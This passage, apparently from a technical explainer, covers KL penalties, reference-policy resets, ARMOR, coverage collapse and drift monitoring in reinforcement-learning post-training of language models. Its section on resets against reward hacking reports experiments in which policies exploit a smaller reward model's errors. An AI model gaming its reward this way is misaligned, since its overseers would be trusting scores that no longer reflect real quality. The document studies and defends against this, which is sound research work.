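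A fixed penalty requires a moderate amount of extra memory and compute. A 32-billion-parameter reference policy at two bytes per weight takes 64 gigabytes. The policy being trained, with its gradients and AdamW's running averages, commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 512 gigabytes, so the reference adds roughly an eighth to that memory. The extra compute goes to scoring every response with the reference, which doesn't have to generate any responses itself.

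### Evidence that the penalty is not enough

In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that training can fail even with an exact checker. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with DAPO. The training reward kept rising, but accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked and then declined. The policy had settled on ways of solving problems that worked on the training set but not on new problems.

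The team resumed training from the best checkpoint with different KL penalties. With $\beta$ at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, accuracy still collapsed, but later. At $\beta=1$, accuracy stayed stable but stopped improving. A second way of estimating the divergence gave the same pattern.

The team blames the weakness described earlier, that the usual penalty barely penalizes the policy when it stops writing things the reference policy used to write. Their measurements after 100 steps of resumed training support this. Raising $\beta$ sharply reduced the divergence that the penalty measures, but the divergence in the opposite direction, of the reference policy from the current one, fell much more slowly.

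These experiments provide less evidence about total drift than they seem to, because the reference policy was the best checkpoint, not the starting model. When the team tried the starting model as the reference, performance deteriorated rapidly. But the policy had already moved away from that model, so the new penalty immediately pulled it back towards a weaker one. A penalty that is present from the first update doesn't undo so much learning at once. The result is therefore a good reason not to add a penalty towards the starting model late in a run, but only weak evidence against using one from the beginning.

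ARMOR, the method the team proposes, drops the penalty and changes the data. In each group of responses to a problem, one comes from the reference policy, and the software picks one that is correct. The policy therefore keeps seeing solutions that it might otherwise lose. The method also replaces both probabilities in the ratio with mixtures, in which the reference policy has a weight of $1-\alpha$. Solving for the points where the clip acts gives

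$$\pi_\theta=(1\pm\varepsilon)\,\pi_{\text{old}}\ \pm\ \varepsilon\,\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}$$

For a token with an old probability of 0.01 and a reference probability of 0.3, with $\varepsilon=0.2$ and $\alpha=0.9$, the range of probabilities in which the token keeps its gradient grows from 0.008–0.012 to about 0.0013–0.0187. ARMOR therefore loosens the limit on a single step and relies on the added responses for stability.

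In the team's tests, the method's accuracy kept improving where DAPO's declined. But the method doesn't limit the distance from the starting model, and its reference policy is a recent checkpoint that the software may replace again. Drawing the added responses from the starting model would protect that model's correct solutions, but only on problems it can already solve.

This use of a reference policy also takes more compute, because the reference policy has to generate responses as well as score them. In one of Ackermann and colleagues' set-ups, generating a batch of responses took 7.4 seconds and the policy update took 0.06 seconds.

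### Reference resets

A fixed penalty that is strong enough to limit drift can also stop useful learning. ProRL uses reference resets to avoid this. Each reset copies a recent snapshot of the policy into the reference policy and clears AdamW's running averages, and then training continues. NVIDIA did this when validation scores dropped or stopped improving. The first stage of the run ended in instability and falling scores. After a reset, the second stage used the same settings and scores rose again. Since the reset also cleared AdamW's running averages, the new reference policy may not fully explain the improvement.

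*Scaling Up RL* justifies resets on the ground, mentioned earlier, that the KL term may come to dominate the loss. However, the value of the loss is a poor guide to this, because it doesn't show how the penalty's gradient compares with the reward's. Under GRPO, the advantages for a problem sum to zero, so when every ratio equals 1, the reward part of the objective averages to zero and any penalty, however small, makes up the whole value.

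When training R1, DeepSeek reset the reference policy every 400 steps, with a KL weight of 0.001 and a clip $\varepsilon$ of 10. R1-Zero was trained with the same reset interval and KL weight. DeepSeek describes the resets as a balance between how far the policy can explore and how stable training is. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that a lower $\varepsilon$ can cut off the gradient for many tokens and make the model worse, and that a higher one may make training unstable.

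A step here means one gradient update, and each round of sampling supplies data for 16 steps. DeepSeek therefore replaced the old policy every 16 steps and the reference policy every 400 steps, or 25 rounds. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, which is 650 rounds, or 26 of the 400-step intervals between reference policy resets.

After each reset, the penalty measures only the change since that reset. If it held a token's rise in probability to 20 per cent within each interval, the token could still become 114 times as likely over 26 intervals, enough to go from 0.008 to 0.9. Over the same 650 rollout steps, a clip that worked perfectly at $\varepsilon=0.2$ would allow a factor of about $10^{51}$, so drift would be much slower with the penalty. The penalty still sets no limit on total drift, because a longer run has more intervals.

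Resets also make the usual record of drift misleading. Training code normally reports the KL divergence from the current reference policy, and at a reset this number drops to about zero although the model has barely changed. NVIDIA recommends resetting after a spike in KL divergence, among other signs. That may well rescue a stalled run, but it makes the policy that has just shifted suddenly the new reference.

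A run with resets can nevertheless leave other abilities intact. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), the peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's report, gives scores from before and after that first stage. Scores rose on 19 of 21 measures, including MMLU (from 89.1 to 91.2) and SimpleQA, a test of factual recall (from 17.8 to 28.2). The score on Arena-Hard, which tests open-ended requests, fell from 77.0 to 73.2. There was no comparison run without resets, so these scores can't show what the resets contributed.

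### Coverage collapse

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, explain why resets might help training reach a high reward at all. Their central quantity is *coverage*, which measures how many attempts a policy needs, on average, to produce one of the best possible responses:

$$\mathcal C_\pi=\mathbb E_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\text{best responses}\mid x)}\right]$$

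A policy that writes a best response one time in six has a coverage of 6, and lower is better. Someone who simply sampled from that policy and kept the best result would need only a handful of attempts. Training ought to be able to exploit this, but the paper proves that it can fail badly. It constructs a problem on which the starting model has a coverage of at most 6 and basic policy-gradient training needs a number of updates $T$ of at least

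$$T=\Omega\!\left(\frac{\mathcal C_{\pi_t}}{\alpha\sqrt g}\right),\qquad \mathcal C_{\pi_t}=\exp\!\big(\Theta(1/\sqrt g)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the largest allowed gap between the average reward and the best possible reward. $\Omega$ and $\Theta$ mean "at least" and "about", up to constant factors. Reducing $g$ from 0.01 to 0.0025 roughly doubles the exponent. This happens because coverage gets exponentially worse partway through training, even while the average reward rises.

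For example, suppose three solutions earn rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, so the average reward is 0.73. An exact update moves each solution's logit in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which gives 0.027, 0.119 and −0.146. The second-best solution gains the most because it is seven times as likely as the best one. With a learning rate of 0.2, the average reward rises to 0.737 and the probability of the best solution falls from 0.1 to 0.0994. This fall is mild and eventually reverses, but in the paper's construction it is exponentially deep, and the best solution becomes so rare that it contributes almost no gradient.

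This failure occurs without a KL penalty, and also with a penalty that uses a fixed reference policy. To come within $g$ of the best reward, the policy must move far from the starting model, so the penalty coefficient $\beta$ can be no larger than about $g$. A penalty that weak starts to pull the policy back noticeably only after the policy has almost stopped producing the best solution.

With resets, the penalty can be strong because each phase needs only a small improvement. If every phase reached its exact optimum, the result would be the starting model reweighted by the reward, as in the earlier calculation for a moving reference. The paper's formula, which allows for imperfect phases, gives 249 phases to come within 0.01 of the best reward for a starting coverage of 6 and $\beta=1$. On at least 80 per cent of problems, the policy would still write best responses at least half as often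 as the starting model.

In this example, that guarantee requires each phase to end within about $6\times10^{-9}$ nats of its ideal target, measured over whole responses. No real training run will come near this, though the condition may not be necessary. The benefit also comes from a $\beta$ comparable in size to the reward, and the penalties used in practice are far weaker. DeepSeek's $\beta$ is 0.001.

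### What the clip adds in the theory

Huang and colleagues analyse resets first without a clip and then with one. Without the clip, the software collects responses once per phase and uses them for many updates, weighting each response by its probability ratio. The strong penalty alone keeps these ratios below a constant, and the number of updates needed to reach a near-best reward grows with $1/g^3$ instead of exponentially.

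The constant is large, at $e^8$ or about 3,000 in the paper's setting, and the clip helps with this. A few responses with enormous weights make the estimated gradient noisy, so training needs more samples to average out the noise. Clipping the weights reduces the number of samples needed. The paper concludes that this is the clip's role and that it does not directly improve optimisation. The penalty keeps the policy in a region where updates make steady progress.

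The separate roles of clipping and the penalty are clearer in a variant that generates fresh responses for every update. It needs no ratios, so there is nothing to clip, but it still needs the penalty. This fits the earlier Countdown experiments, in which training on fresh data collapsed while the clip was inactive.

The theory greatly simplifies training. It treats a whole response as one action and uses plain gradient steps, without AdamW or GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. Its positive results also assume that training adjusts only a linear layer on top of fixed features, and that the reward is linear in the same features. The failure result covers a worst case, so it shows that collapse can happen but not how often it does.

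It also depends on graded rewards. When a checker gives only 1 or 0, the average reward on a problem is the probability of a right answer, so one can't fall while the other rises. Many recipes use graded rewards, such as *DAPO*'s penalty for overlong responses. Even with 1-or-0 rewards, the average across problems can rise while success on the hardest ones falls, because all the problems share the model's weights. Ackermann and colleagues saw something like this when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without a penalty. On problem categories that the model had solved less than 20 per cent of the time, accuracy rose from 11.7 to 15.2 per cent in 250 steps, then slipped to 14.3 per cent by step 1,000. On the easiest categories, it rose from 83.0 to 87.0 per cent and then to 87.9 per cent over the same periods.

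Finally, good coverage does not limit drift, because a policy that always writes the same correct solution has perfect coverage but may be very far from the starting model. The theory supports resets as a way to reach a high reward, but gives no reason to think that they preserve the rest of the model's behaviour.

### Resets against reward hacking

A learned reward can mislead training, so it puts resets to a harder test. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and let a large reward model stand in for human judges. A smaller reward model learned from the large one's choices, the policy trained against the smaller one, and the large one then compared the policy's summaries with reference summaries. A policy that exploited the small model's errors would therefore lose in the final comparison. The table gives the share of comparisons each policy won:

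| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference policy | Reset every 200 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 17.8 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 16.4 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.1 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

The team made only one update per batch, so clipping had no effect. They tuned $\beta$ separately for each method. For the Pythia models, they tried values from 0.03 to 0.1 with a fixed reference policy and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets. The runs with resets combined a strong penalty with a moving reference, much as Huang and colleagues recommend on theoretical grounds.

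Resets seem to do more than weaken the penalty. In theory, a run with $\beta=0.3$ and five resets has about the same target policy as one with $\beta=0.06$ and no resets. The two runs got similar scores from the small reward model, but the run with resets scored much higher on the large one. Gradually lowering $\beta$ during training also helped, but less than resets did. These results count against the explanation in *Scaling Up RL*, at least for learned rewards.

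When the team plotted these scores against KL divergence from the initial model, resets did better than every fixed-penalty weight they tried. Reward hacking therefore seems to depend on the direction a policy moves as well as the distance. Their explanation is that late in each phase, after the reward has levelled off, the gradient shrinks and the policy settles in regions where small changes hardly affect the reward. The small reward model was more accurate in such regions. The supporting proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, which language models don't have, so the measurements are better evidence than the proof.

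The advantage of resets on summaries may not be general. On a second task, following general instructions, resets did better than a fixed penalty on only one of three model sizes. Resets won 17.4, 27.1 and 49.2 per cent of comparisons, and the fixed penalty won 16.9, 27.6 and 52.8 per cent.

Resets can also be slow. Longer phases gave better results on summaries, but 400 updates per phase took too much compute, so the team used 200. On the instruction task, the two methods took about equally long to reach their best checkpoints.

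The team's preferred remedy drops the reference policy and penalises the squared length of the gradient. Its win rates on the instruction task were 18.5, 29.2 and 59.2 per cent. In the GSM8K test with a language model as judge, it raised the larger model's accuracy to 67.8 per cent, compared with 55.5 per cent for the KL penalty. It more than doubled the time for an update, from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds in one set-up, but this hardly matters because generation took 7.4 seconds. The method addresses reward hacking but not drift, since it puts no limit on distance from the starting model, which the team considers an advantage.

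### Measuring drift without penalising it

Developers can also leave the objective as it is, measure divergence from the starting model at regular intervals, and stop or review the run when the divergence passes a threshold. This suits recipes like *DAPO* because it doesn't slow learning before that point.

One direction of the measurement is cheap. Before training, the starting model $\pi_0$ writes $N$ responses to a fixed set of prompts, and the software stores them with their log probabilities. At each check, the current policy scores the same text:

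$$\hat D=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_t\ln\frac{\pi_0(o_{i,t}\mid q_i,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q_i,o_{i,<t})}$$

On average, this equals the KL divergence of the starting model from the current policy over whole responses. Computing it doesn't require generating new text or keeping the starting model in memory. With 1,000 stored responses and a check every 25 rollout steps, the policy scores 1,000 extra responses for every 204,800 that *DAPO* generates.

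KL divergence measured on the starting model's responses rises sharply when a behaviour disappears, but only slightly when a new one appears. The usual KL penalty barely changes when a behaviour disappears. Detecting new behaviour requires the opposite direction, in which the current policy generates the responses and the starting model scores them. The experiments in *ARMOR* tracked both directions, but measured drift from the best checkpoint rather than the starting model.

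The prompts should include tasks outside the training set, such as letters, translations and requests the model ought to refuse. A penalty could cover these too, but it would need responses to them in every batch, while a monitor needs them only at each check. A monitor is also less likely to give a misleading measure of drift, because its measurement is not part of the objective. Training pushes down whatever divergence a penalty measures, and in the ARMOR experiments that divergence fell much faster than its unpenalised counterpart.

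Choosing the threshold is the hard part. *Scaling Up RL* lists KL divergence, entropy, response length and validation scores as signals for intervention, but describes the triggers in words, as a KL spike, a marked decline or a plateau. A single number for all models would make little sense, since the same divergence can accompany very different losses in performance. Calibrating the threshold for each model and task is more defensible, because Shenfeld and colleagues found that divergence predicted forgetting fairly well across runs that shared both. A developer could make several short runs, plot the performance loss on unrelated tests against the divergence, and set the threshold below the point where the loss becomes unacceptable. Applying that threshold to a long run requires extrapolation, so the developer should keep running the tests as well.

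The average change can also be small even when the policy has completely reversed at a few positions. It would be sensible to record the largest changes as well as the mean, and to have someone read the responses where they occur.

A stopping rule limits drift more firmly than a small penalty does, because a high reward can't outweigh it. The limit holds only on the prompts measured, and the policy can overshoot between checks. The rule also doesn't steer the policy. Once a run reaches the threshold, the developer has to accept the model, go back to an earlier checkpoint or change the training, and may lose improvements that would have been harmless.

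Limiting the number of updates is cruder and adds almost no overhead. In the second stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that more steps with such rewards may lead to reward hacking. A step limit doesn't measure how far the policy has moved, but it caps how long the policy can keep moving in a bad direction.
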